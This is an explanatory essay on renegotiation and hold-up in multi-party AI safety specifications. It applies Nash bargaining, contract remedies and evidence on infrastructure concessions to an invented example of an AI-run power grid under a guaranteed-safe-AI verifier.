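# Renegotiation and Hold-Up in Multi-Party AI Safety Specifications

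## What is being agreed when several parties share one AI safety specification?

A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes an AI system must avoid, or of how probable those outcomes may be. When an AI system affects several parties, such as the company that runs it and the public body that answers for its failures, they may want to agree on a single specification and have a machine enforce it. As with other long-term agreements, one party may later ask to reopen the deal (renegotiation) or use money that another party has already sunk into it to extract better terms (hold-up). Economists have studied both problems for decades using contract theory, bargaining theory and the theory of repeated games, mostly with firms, workers and governments in mind. Very little published work connects these theories to AI specifications, so the theorems and most of the evidence come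 from other fields, and extending them to AI is usually an untested inference.

### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a shared specification its clearest form. It describes "guaranteed safe AI" as a family of approaches with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings that gives the possible next states, and their probabilities, for each state and action. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) within that world model. The verifier computes or bounds this number, ideally with a proof certificate that outsiders can check. A system passes if the verifier's result lies within a permissible range.

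An AI might run a regional power grid, deciding minute by minute which plants generate and how much reserve to keep ready. One specification, with a figure invented for illustration, might be that the probability of a blackout affecting more than a million people must not exceed 1 in 1,000 in any year. The world model would cover the network, the weather, demand and equipment failure rates. Where the odds are unknown, as with some human behaviour, the model can include a set of possibilities, and the verifier must then check each one. If the verifier finds that the blackout probability is between 2 and 8 in 10,000, the system passes. If it can only narrow the probability to between 2 and 15 in 10,000, the system fails, even though the true probability may be well below the limit.

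One line of such a specification can hide an important assumption. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives the example of requiring a probability below 1 in 10,000 that someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. For a power grid, whether the AI meets this limit depends heavily on what "nothing" means. If no one else would be balancing supply and demand, doing nothing means the grid collapses, and almost anything the AI does looks harmless by comparison. If human staff would be running the control room, the same conduct might fail. A party that wanted lax terms could accept the 1 in 10,000 limit and argue for a baseline that makes it easier to meet.

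The parties can similarly disagree about the world model, because the guarantee holds only relative to it. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof of compliance over n steps justifies confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per day and n is 365 days, the bound is about 96%. The remaining doubt about the model, up to about 4%, is much larger than a blackout ceiling of 0.1%, so two parties could agree on the ceiling and still disagree about how safe the grid is.

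The framework does offer a common check to parties who distrust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that certificates let everyone confirm, with minimal trust between them, that a system conforms to a specification they can all audit. They compare this to the role of verification in nuclear treaties. The comparison is fair within limits, since a certificate can settle whether the system meets the specification, but not whether the specification is the right one or whether the parties will still want it in five years.

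### Where the bargaining comes in

No calculation yields the number 1 in 1,000. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the specification encodes society's risk criteria, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Someone has to choose the ceiling, the definition of a blackout, the baseline and the contents of the world model, and each choice will suit some parties better than others.

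The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, addressed this problem in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check that another AI stays within agreed limits. Dalrymple, who directed the programme, had planned in the thesis for groups of stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risk, with "quantitative bargaining solutions" to help them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals dated 15 October, offered £3.4 million for work on the social side of the programme. Its open problems included which social choice mechanisms or bargaining solutions could best handle "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences", and how to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents may happen against the number of deaths they cause. Nuclear power and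 aviation already use such curves. Parties negotiating a curve would have more to trade than parties negotiating a single ceiling, since one side could accept looser limits on small outages in return for stricter limits on large ones.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, six teams received funding. One, led by the social choice theorist Markus Brill, works on aggregating safety preferences.

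The programme's hopes for a wider agreement have since shrunk. Dalrymple argued in his 2024 thesis that a deal among the powers developing AI could sustain itself. If a route to AI with quantitative guarantees ended the period of acute risk in less than 15 years, and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way, then following it could become a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching strategy alone. He presented this as the result of a simplified model, and it depends heavily on those two numbers.

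In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that the agency had stopped choosing a team to build specialised machine learning for the programme. He did not mention international agreement. Nora Ammann, by then programme director, discusses it in version 2.0 of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely" and that the programme has turned towards making society more resilient. She keeps the bargaining question but makes it harder by including cases in which information about the parties' attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain. She also observes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Her remark concerns portable certificates, but it applies just as well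 when a party that was willing last year no longer is.

None of these documents names a formal specification that several parties bargained over and that now governs a running system. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the leading AI companies decide whether risk is acceptable using capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do, and methods for judging a system's overall risk remain "underdeveloped". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement on where research should go, calls human disagreement over how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem" and leaves ways of balancing it to future work. The power sector has at least a related research project, *ARIA SAGEflex*, on safeguarded AI agents to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries in Great Britain. The project starts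 from the premise that system operators will not adopt the most scalable kind of AI coordination while it lacks safety guarantees. An agreed specification for a grid is therefore plausible in the future but still hypothetical.

### The grid example

In an invented example, a company (the Operator) and a public body (the Authority) can together earn 100 from an AI that runs a power grid. The Authority must first spend 10 on closing its old control room. If they fail to agree, each can still get 20 by other means. This 20 is each party's outside option, which is what it would get if it left the agreement or never joined.

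The surplus is how much more the parties get in total by agreeing than they would get from their outside options. Here it is 100 − 10 − 20 − 20 = 50. Any split that gives each side at least its outside option, after costs, beats having no deal, and a surplus of 50 allows many such splits.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose among them, now known as the Nash bargaining solution (a different idea from the Nash equilibrium). Of all the feasible outcomes, take the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

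- The parties never settle on an outcome if another would make both of them better off.
- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- The scale on which each party measures its payoff makes no difference.
- Striking out options that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged.

If the Operator's share of the 100 is x, its gain is x − 20. The Authority receives 100 − x, pays 10 for the control room and gives up its outside option of 20, so its gain is 70 − x. The product (x − 20)(70 − x) is zero at x = 20 and x = 70, and it peaks halfway between, at x = 45.

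| Operator's gross share | Authority's gross share | Authority's share after the 10 | Operator's gain | Authority's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 45 | 55 | 45 | 25 | 25 | 625 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 400 |

So the Operator takes 45 gross and the Authority 55, and each nets 45. An even split of the 100 would leave the Authority to bear the whole cost of the control room. When value passes freely between the parties, as it does here, the solution gives each party its own outside option plus half the surplus, or 20 + 25.

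The Operator and the Authority divide these sums indirectly, by setting a blackout ceiling in the safety specification. A looser ceiling saves the Operator money because the AI can run power lines closer to their limits and buy less reserve, but the Authority is accountable for the extra outages. We assume that loosening the ceiling moves value one for one from the Authority to the Operator, and that the ceiling of 1 in 1,000 gives the split of 45 to 55.

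Fixing the total at 100 is a large simplification. A real blackout destroys value for both sides. The last step of tightening may also reduce the Operator's payoff by far more than it raises the Authority's, in which case the total would change as the ceiling moved. Nash's rule can handle this because it maximises the product of the parties' gains over whatever outcomes are feasible, but it would no longer give an equal split. The assumption is useful because it makes the conflict clear, since no change to the ceiling alone can benefit both parties while the total is fixed.

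*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) uses an idea similar to outside options. Each stakeholder has a minimum bar and approves a proposed deployment if, by that stakeholder's own criterion, it does at least as well as whatever would otherwise be deployed. The task is to find an option that everyone approves or to certify that none exists. Options can be mixtures, such as sending 90% of traffic to a strong but risky model and 10% to a robust fallback. If the outside options are the bars, the Operator approves any x of 20 or more and the Authority any x of 70 or less.

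*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy, Brill and colleagues, 2026) applies voting theory to the question of which options a group should consent to at all. Its examples include the AI limits that grid operators must set. One of its rules, the disapproval veto core, protects minorities. For example, a coalition of 30% of the voters can block an option if every member disapproves of it and ranks it in the bottom 30% of the possibilities. With only two voters, each can block any option that it disapproves of and ranks in its bottom half. In the grid example, the Operator would block every x below 20 and the Authority every x above 70, leaving the values from 20 to 70. This application is an inference and does not come from the paper.

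That is the range in which a deal beats no deal, and the rule does not choose within it. Dong and colleagues intentionally leave that choice to a later stage. The Nash solution makes the choice, and the result depends on the parties' outside options. A serious objection is that a party's ability to walk away may have nothing to do with safety, yet a party with a better alternative gets a blackout ceiling closer to the one it prefers. A vote among the people affected by blackouts would weigh their views equally, but in the grid example they are represented only through the Authority. However, a specification that ignores outside options may give a party less than it could get alone, and that party would then have no reason to sign or to stay.

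### Three ways to reopen the agreement

The design allows for some reopening of the specification. In Dalrymple's thesis, specifications and world models are kept under version control, like software, and people audit each proposed patch. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A specification that nobody could amend would lock in every mistake in the first world model. The important question for the parties is how amendments are made.

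Renegotiation by consent leaves every party at least as well off as the existing terms would. Suppose better weather forecasts raise the grid's total from 100 to 110. The surplus rises to 60, and the parties could move to gross shares of 50 and 60, so that each nets 50 instead of 45, without either having to make a threat. Under the one-for-one assumption, a deal like this always needs a new source of value, because changing the ceiling alone only redistributes the original 100.

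Renegotiation under pressure is a change that one party accepts only because the other threatens to leave or to withhold something. For example, the Operator might threaten to stop supplying the data the verifier depends on unless it gets a looser ceiling. If the Authority gives in, it ends up worse off than under the existing terms but better off than it expects to be after a breakdown. The Authority is an easy target because it can't recover the 10 it spent on the control room if the deal collapses. A demand that exploits this is called hold-up.

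A party can also leave and take its outside option, which ends the agreement if there are only two parties. For a grid, ending the agreement cannot mean just switching the AI off. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling the controller of a moving self-driving car would be unsafe, and that such systems need a trustworthy backup that can bring them to a safe state. The quality of the grid's backup would therefore affect how much each side is harmed if the agreement ends, and so how strong a threat to leave is. For that reason, the backup controller belongs in the bargaining, although it looks like a purely engineering matter.

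Consent is hard to distinguish from pressure in a log, because both end in a patch that both parties have approved. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to know whether the Authority would have accepted the looser ceiling without the threat, and a threat need not leave a trace. The Authority may also agree to a looser ceiling without any pressure, if new data persuade it that blackouts do less damage than it had feared, and the patch will look the same. The verifier cannot help, because it checks the AI only against the current specification. Having a machine refuse every amendment would not be enough either, since it would also refuse the better deal at 110.

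## What is the hold-up problem, and how can a safety agreement create one?

Hold-up begins when one party makes an investment that it cannot take back. This weakens its position outside the agreement or strengthens the other party's, and the other party then reopens the terms. A party that foresees this invests less than would be best for the two together, or refuses to sign, so hold-up can do harm even if nobody carries it out. In the grid example, the Authority can work out before it signs that closing its control room will make it easier to pressure.

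### The printing press and the car body

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate hold-up with a printing press. Its owner leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers running costs of $1,500 a day and a purchase price equivalent to $4,000 a day. A second publisher in the area would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its offer to slightly more than $3,500 and still get its printing, because the owner has no better use for the press. The owner then loses almost $2,000 a day. Hold-up can take the difference between what an asset earns with its present partner and what it would earn with the next best one. If there were no second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere for the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running costs, and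 $3,000 a day would be at risk.

The owner can also hold up the publisher. If the publisher has no other press at hand, the owner can invent breakdowns or maintenance bills and ask for more than $5,500, knowing that a newspaper can't wait for a court to rule.

Oliver Williamson had described the underlying change in 1975. A buyer may choose among many suppliers before signing but deal with very few afterwards, which gives those few room for opportunism. In 1984 Paul Grout modeled the argument as bargaining between a firm and a union that cannot sign binding wage contracts. In 1988 Oliver Hart and John Moore modeled a buyer and a seller who can sign a contract but cannot commit to leaving it unchanged.

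A contract clause that protects one party from hold-up can expose the other to it. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body, which would not invest in the stamping equipment without that promise. Because General Motors could no longer threaten to buy elsewhere, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, barred Fisher from charging it more than other carmakers for similar bodies, and sent price disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed bodies then jumped. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors thought the price too high, Fisher refused to build its plants next to the assembly lines, and General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Ronald Coase sharply disputed this account in 2000, so the case is more useful as an illustration of hold-up than as proof of it.

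Klein and colleagues conclude that the more an asset's value depends on one partner, the more likely one firm is to own both sides. Ownership matters partly because it carries the residual control right, the right to decide whatever the agreement leaves undecided. A public authority could in principle buy its AI operator, but common ownership is not an option for two rival companies or two governments.

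### Why the Authority refuses to sign

The Authority expected to net 45 when it bargained before closing its control room. If the two parties bargain again afterwards, the 10 is already spent, and the Authority's outside option has fallen to 10 because it can no longer run the grid itself. The Operator's outside option has risen to 60, assuming it can now sell its services as the only supplier left. The surplus is 100 − 60 − 10 = 30, so the Nash solution gives each party its outside option plus 15.

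| When the parties bargain | Operator's outside option | Authority's outside option | Gross split (Operator, Authority) | Authority's net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 20 | 20 | 45, 55 | 45 |
| After it, if outside options had not moved | 20 | 20 | 50, 50 | 40 |
| After it, with the new outside options | 60 | 10 | 75, 25 | 15 |

The middle row separates two effects. Sinking the 10 costs the Authority only 5, because the parties ignore money already spent when they bargain again, so the Authority bears all of it instead of half. The change in outside options costs it another 25. With these totals, the Authority would still sign if the gap between the two outside options were 40 or less, but here it is 50.

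The Authority nets 15 if it signs and 20 if it stays out, so it stays out. Both parties end up with 20 and forgo the gain of 50 that they could have shared. The Operator would have been better off if it could not have made its demand. It can promise not to make the demand, but after the closure it would gain 30 by breaking that promise, and the Authority knows this.

The outcome depends heavily on how the parties bargain. The Nash solution starts with 60 for the Operator and 10 for the Authority, then divides what is left. Under a rule associated with the economist John Sutton, a threat to leave counts only if leaving would give a party more than the bargain would. The parties would then start from an even split of the 100. The Operator would turn down 50 because it could get 60 elsewhere, and the Authority would raise its offer to 60 and no further. That leaves the Authority with 40 gross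 and 30 net, so it would sign. The Nash solution suits a dispute in which the Operator keeps earning at its outside rate, perhaps by running the grid with no agreed ceiling while the Authority copes without a control room. Sutton's rule suits one in which the Operator must leave for good to earn anything.

### Paying in advance

Under the Nash version, an advance payment can make the deal worthwhile for both parties. If the Operator pays 5 before the closure, the Authority nets 20 and no longer loses by signing. Any payment between 5 and 55 leaves both parties at least as well off as having no deal, and a payment of 30 restores the original 45 each. The Operator has to hand over the money before the control room closes, because it could renegotiate a promise to pay later. The Authority might then take the money and keep the room open, but an escrow agent who releases the payment on closure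 would prevent this.

In these models, the parties can easily pay each other. Edlin and Reichelstein, whose work on remedies comes up below, include an up-front payment that divides the gains from contracting in any way the parties like. Such a payment may be much harder to arrange when the parties are trading safety. The Operator cannot deliver a safer grid in advance, because the AI takes over only when the control room closes. It could pay cash, but the public might think a regulator that takes cash from the company it supervises has been bought, and a payment into the treasury does not help the people who sit through the blackouts. Governments that regard each other as threats may have no form of payment that both would accept. A payment in kind is sometimes possible. If the Operator paid the 10 for closing the room, the Authority would net 25 and would sign.

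The prospect of future business can replace an advance payment. Klein and colleagues argue that a partner will behave if it expects a stream of profits from the relationship worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. The Operator's one-time gain is 30, so it must value continued good relations at more than that. If providing those profits costs too much, the parties make no deal. The arrangement also fails if everyone knows when the last round will be, because the partner will cheat in that round, so nobody will trust it in the round before, and so on back to the start. An AI agreement could face this problem once one party expects to stop needing the other.

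### How much investment is lost

Closing the control room costs a fixed 10, but most investments can vary in size, and hold-up makes them smaller. Suppose one party spends i on something useful only within the partnership, such as a detailed world model of this particular grid, and this gives the two parties a combined return of 20√i. One more unit of spending brings in 10/√i, so spending more is worthwhile until 10/√i equals 1, at i = 100. The return is then 200 and the net gain is 100.

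Now suppose the parties bargain over the return after the money is spent, and the investor keeps half. It receives 10√i, and one more unit of spending brings it only 5/√i, so it stops at i = 25, where that equals the unit's cost. The return is 100 and the net gain is 75, a quarter less than the possible 100. If the investor had spent the efficient 100, it would have received exactly 100 back, for no net gain. In general, an investor who keeps a share s spends 100s².

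| Share of the return that the investor keeps | Amount invested | Total return | Net gain for both | Investor's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 56.25 | 150 | 93.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 25 | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| 25% | 6.25 | 50 | 43.75 | 6.25 |

An advance payment does not solve this problem. It can persuade the investor to sign, but the investor still receives only half the return on each extra unit of spending, and so still spends only 25.

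Parties also spend money to protect themselves. Klein and colleagues note that a publisher may keep standby presses that would otherwise not be worth having, and that firms choose less specialised equipment to avoid being locked in. The Authority might pay 15 for a skeleton staff to keep its old room usable, which would keep both outside options at 20. The later bargain would then give each side 50, and the Authority would net 25 after spending 10 and 15, more than it would get by staying out. The total gain would drop from 50 to 35. A theory of trade would count the 15 as entirely wasted, but in a power grid some of it buys safety, because the room is also a working backup, which Dalrymple and colleagues want anyway.

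### What a contract can do about it

The theory assumes that a contract can't order the investor to spend 100, because a court cannot verify the investment or because nobody can describe it well enough in advance. An accountant can confirm that a team spent 100 on a world model, but not that it spent the money on the parts that matter. The remedies therefore change the later bargaining instead of dictating the investment.

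Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, start from Hart and Moore's model, in which a court can see that no trade took place but not whether the buyer refused the goods or the seller failed to supply them. They add one assumption, that the court can verify delivery. A simple option contract then leads both parties to invest and trade efficiently. The contract lets the seller decide whether to deliver and fixes one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. The buyer can no longer drive down the price by refusing the goods and blaming the seller. Such contracts have also eased hold-up in laboratory tests.

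In an AI agreement, the closest equivalent to verified delivery might be the verifier's certificate that the system meets the ceiling. An option contract could then entitle the Operator to deploy the AI at a fixed price whenever it holds such a certificate. This would work only to the extent that the certificate covers what the Authority cares about, including the accuracy of the world model.

Another approach is to design the renegotiation itself. Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994), in *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information*, showed that a contract can typically secure efficient investment and the best sharing of risk by setting a default that applies when talks fail and giving one party all the bargaining power. That party collects every gain from renegotiation, so it has reason to invest efficiently. The other party gets only what the default gives it, so the default has to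 reward its investment. The contract can shift bargaining power by making stalling cost one party money every day, either through a fine for delay or through a deposit that is later returned without interest.

Ordinary legal remedies may be enough to solve the hold-up problem. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) studies a fixed-price contract that the parties can renegotiate. Suppose the Operator spends money to lower the cost of running the AI in each district, and the AI is equally likely to turn out to suit 4 districts or 12. The parties sign a contract for 8.

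If 12 districts suit the AI, the Operator has a right to only 8 of them. It must bargain over the other 4 and keeps half of its savings there, so it earns savings on the equivalent of 10 districts, while the two parties together gain on 12. Edlin and Reichelstein call this shortfall a hold-up tax. If only 4 districts suit the AI, the Operator can still insist on all 8, and the Authority has to pay it to accept fewer. The Operator then earns savings on the equivalent of 6 districts, while the two parties together gain on only 4. Edlin and Reichelstein call this excess a breach subsidy. On average, the Operator's savings and the joint gain both cover 8 districts, so the Operator invests the right amount. The same contract works for any constant division of the bargaining gains, even if the parties misjudged beforehand who would have more bargaining power.

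This result holds for specific performance, where a court orders the parties to do exactly what they signed. The more common remedy is expectation damages, where a party may leave the contract if it compensates the other enough to make it as well off as performance would have. In the grid example, an Operator that left to collect 60 would owe the Authority 45, the difference between the promised 55 and the 10 that the Authority could get alone. The Operator would keep 15 instead of the 45 it had under the contract, so its threat to leave would not be credible.

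A court can order specific performance by observing only delivery and payment, but to award damages it must also put a figure on the loss, which here means pricing a safer grid. Edlin and Reichelstein find that damages generally fail when both parties invest, because the party that breaks the contract receives no breach subsidy. Specific performance can work when both invest, if the division of the gains is constant and a technical condition holds on how costs and values depend on the investments. The protection also disappears if neither side would sue. All of this assumes a court with power over both parties. A national regulator and a domestic company have such a court, but two governments usually do not. Whether software such as a blockchain contract could replace the court is a separate question.

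### Where contracts stop helping

The Operator's spending in the districts example lowers its own costs. Economists call this a selfish investment, and the remedies above suit it. But a cooperative investment benefits the other party directly, as when a supplier's spending makes the goods more valuable to the buyer. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) shows that for cooperative investments, parties who cannot commit not to renegotiate do as well by signing nothing and bargaining afterwards.

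To see why, suppose that the whole 20√i in the earlier formula now goes to the investor's partner. With no contract, the two bargain after the investor has spent, and the investor gets half, so it invests 25. With a contract to trade at a fixed price, the investor receives that price however little it spent, so it invests nothing. The fixed price protected the selfish investor, but it removes the cooperative investor's only reason to spend.

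The result requires that the investment be purely cooperative and that the parties be unable to rule out renegotiation. It also depends on what the parties know. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, finds that contracts are generally valuable in the same setting under a different assumption about what the buyer and seller know.

A court can also strengthen the incentive to invest if it can measure what the investor spent. Che and Chung (1999), in *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*, compared three kinds of damages for cooperative investments. Expectation damages induced no investment. A sum fixed in the contract did better but fell short of the efficient outcome. Reliance damages, which reimburse the investor's unrecoverable spending, achieved the efficient outcome if the parties could renegotiate. Later work found that this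 result does not hold for investments that benefit both sides.

Suppose that the Operator in the grid example owes reliance damages and must repay the Authority's 10 if the agreement breaks down. The Authority's outside option rises to 20 and the Operator's falls to 50. The surplus is still 30, so the Operator gets 65 and the Authority gets 35, or 25 after subtracting its 10. The Authority therefore signs. No money changes hands unless the deal collapses, which may suit a regulator that cannot accept an upfront payment. The remedy would be too small if rebuilding the control room and retraining its staff cost far more than closing it had.

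Complexity is another obstacle. In 1999, Ilya Segal analyzed contracts between parties who might want to trade any of many goods, where only later events will reveal the right one. He showed that if the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, even the best contract does hardly better than none as the number of possible goods grows. A safety specification is much like this, because the parties know they will need patches but can't list them in advance, let alone price them.

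*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, a reply to both results, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It models renegotiation as bargaining with no fixed end. The contract gives one party the authority to set the terms of trade and the other a permanent option to trade on those terms. The bargaining then has several equilibria, and the threat of ending up in a bad one can deter a party from underinvesting. An efficient equilibrium generally exists, but only because there are several equilibria, so the parties could still end up in an inefficient one.

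### Which AI investments are exposed

No published work measures hold-up in AI safety agreements, so what follows applies the theory by inference.

Dismantled fallbacks are the clearest case. A party that closes a control room, retires an older system or lets trained staff go has worsened its own outside option and may have improved its partner's. This case is also the easiest to remedy. An outsider can check whether a building has closed and what the closure cost, so advance payments, reimbursement if the agreement breaks down, and cost sharing are all feasible.

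Hold-up can be worse for a party that discloses information than for one that makes an ordinary investment. Suppose that the Authority gives the Operator a list of weak points in the network, and that the list is worth 10 to the Operator whether or not the agreement lasts. The total rises to 110 and the Operator's outside option rises from 60 to 70, so the surplus stays at 30. The Authority still gets 25, and the Operator takes the entire 10. In the standard model, an investor loses part of the return because its asset is worth little elsewhere, but a discloser can lose all of it because the information is worth just as much to the recipient after the agreement ends and cannot be given back. The same would hold for an AI company that explained to a competitor how it had found a dangerous flaw. The company might still explain it if it valued the competitor's safety for its own sake, which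 the model leaves out.

Shared evaluations are an intermediate case. If the Authority builds tests around the Operator's particular logs and controls, it risks losing whatever value the tests would not have on another system. If they kept 70% of their value elsewhere, only 30% would be at risk. The investment is also partly cooperative, because the Operator benefits when the tests reveal faults. A court would struggle to judge whether the tests were good or merely numerous. Training people in formal verification carries much less risk, because they can use their skills on other projects.

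## How does bargaining power move once an AI system is in service?

In the grid example, the Authority loses its leverage on the day it closes its control room. Over a long agreement, though, power can shift several times, and not always towards the same party. Economists and political scientists have studied such shifts in mines, oil fields, factories and toll roads.

### The obsolescing bargain

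In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described what he called the obsolescing bargain between multinational companies and the governments of the countries where they invest. Before it builds, a mining company can choose among several countries, and it has capital and skills that the host government lacks, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, so the government can raise taxes, demand part ownership or seize the mine.

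Sunk cost is only part of the explanation. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the host also learns. Local firms pick up the technology and may become able to replace the investor, and if the mine earns more than expected, the original terms start to look too generous.

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites the management scholar Stephen Kobrin, who counted at least 1,535 foreign-owned firms that 76 developing countries forced to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976, through seizure, forced sale or forced changes to contracts. These firms held 4.4% of the book value of all foreign-owned firms in those countries. Kobrin concluded that only a small minority of the countries carried out mass seizures for ideological reasons, and that the other governments were trying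 to gain more control over foreign investors. The count leaves out milder measures, such as Britain's increase in its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982.

Natural resources fit Vernon's pattern best. Hajzler (2011), in *Resource Based FDI and Expropriation in Developing Economies*, reports that governments are more likely to expropriate resource projects than others. Yet the countries most inclined to expropriate also receive a larger share of their foreign investment in resources. In his model, this happens because a risky government can sell mineral rights at a discount, which compensates the investor in advance, much as a payment from the Operator before the closure would compensate the Authority.

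### Who reopens infrastructure contracts

Concessions, in which a government gives a private company the right to run a public service for a fixed period, are closer to the grid example. J. Luis Guasch of the World Bank assembled data on about 1,000 concessions awarded in Latin America and the Caribbean between the mid-1980s and 2000. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) counted as a renegotiation any significant change to a contract that its own clauses did not provide for, which excluded scheduled price reviews.

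| Sector | Concessions | Renegotiated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 273 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Energy | 256 | 25 | 9.7% |
| Transport | 276 | 151 | 54.7% |
| Water and sanitation | 137 | 102 | 74.4% |
| All | 942 | 281 | 29.8% |

The contracts were meant to run for 15 to 30 years, but the first renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, and 85% came within four years. The operator asked for the change in 61% of cases, the government in 26%, and both together in 13%. The changes usually favored operators. Of the renegotiated contracts, 69% ended with delayed investment targets and 62% with higher prices for users, while only 19% ended with lower prices.

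Vernon's pattern would suggest the opposite, because the operators had sunk money into pipes and roads that the governments could have exploited. But the governments no longer ran the service, and a city cannot go without water while it looks for a new company. Guasch thinks renegotiation was rarer in telecommunications and energy partly because governments there usually had other suppliers to turn to. The telecommunications figure is weak evidence for this, since nearly all of those projects were outright privatisations, but the gap between energy and water remains large.

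These figures do not show how much of the renegotiation was hold-up. Some of the contracts ran into currency crashes that nobody had planned for, and an operator may ask for a change that benefits everyone. But renegotiation so soon after signing suggests that many operators expected it when they bid. Guasch warns that if bidders expect to renegotiate, an auction may select the company most skilled at renegotiating instead of the most efficient one. An AI developer could likewise win a contract by accepting a strict blackout ceiling and then ask to loosen it two years later.

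Renegotiation occurred in 17% of concessions where a regulatory body existed and in 61% where none did. Part of that gap may reflect other differences between the countries, but having a regulator still mattered in Guasch's statistical analysis, which controlled for many other factors.

The problem continued after 2000. Guasch, Benitez and colleagues (2014) report in *The Renegotiation of PPP Contracts* that 68% of contracts in the region were renegotiated, with an average delay of one year. Governments had cancelled only about 5% of projects, and the paper argues that they seldom refuse a request and let the operator leave. Operators know this, so they keep asking. Even Chile, one of the more experienced countries, renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions that its public works ministry awarded between 1992 and 2005, according to the book chapter *Renegotiations* (2014).

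### Starting small

Thomas and Worrall (1994) explain how an investment agreement can hold even when no court can make a government keep its promises. In their model, a company invests an amount I each year, which produces output r(I) and is then used up. The host government can pay the company its agreed share or keep everything. If it keeps everything, the company never invests there again. The model has no final year, so the agreement cannot unravel backwards from a known last year.

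The host keeps the agreement as long as

t + αV ≥ r(I)

Here t is what the host receives this year, V is the value of everything it expects from next year on, and α is the discount factor, which is how much the host values a payment next year relative to the same payment now. The left side is the value of staying in the agreement, and the right side is the value of seizing the output.

If the efficient investment would tempt the host to seize it, the company could invest less every year. Thomas and Worrall show that it can do better by also delaying the host's payments. A host that cares only about the total discounted value of its payments loses nothing by waiting. As the payments come closer, the host has more to lose from a breakdown, so the company can safely invest more. Investment therefore never falls over time. The host's expected future payoff grows and the company's shrinks, as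 Vernon described, but here both sides agreed to this at the start.

In one of their examples, good and bad years are equally likely. Output is 4√I in a good year and zero in a bad one, so expected output is 2√I and the efficient investment is 1. With a discount factor α of 7/8, the company starts by investing about 0.26. In a good year this produces about 2.03, which the host could seize. The company pays the host nothing that year but promises it payments, starting the following year, that will then be worth 2.32 in total. Discounted back one year, they are worth 2.03, just enough to keep the host in the agreement.

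| Good years so far | Investment if α = 7/8 | Investment if α = 5/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

With α at 7/8, investment reaches the efficient level after three good years. With α at 5/8, it starts lower and stops at 0.83, because the future is never valuable enough to protect the full amount. In this example, investment never reaches the efficient level if α is below 2/3. The host might be impatient because it is short of money or its leaders expect to lose office.

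The staging in the model resembles what some companies do. Thomas and Worrall mention Imperial Oil, which cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981 after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. When the project resumed, the company split the investment into six stages, and an executive explained that it wanted to make sure the incentives were still there.

### Why some bargains hold

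In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) later tested Vernon's idea outside mining and oil by studying 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Relative bargaining power explained the outcomes, but it did not shift steadily towards the hosts. Hosts could gain power where technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a global network. Where technology kept changing, the original bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the company's power could even grow.

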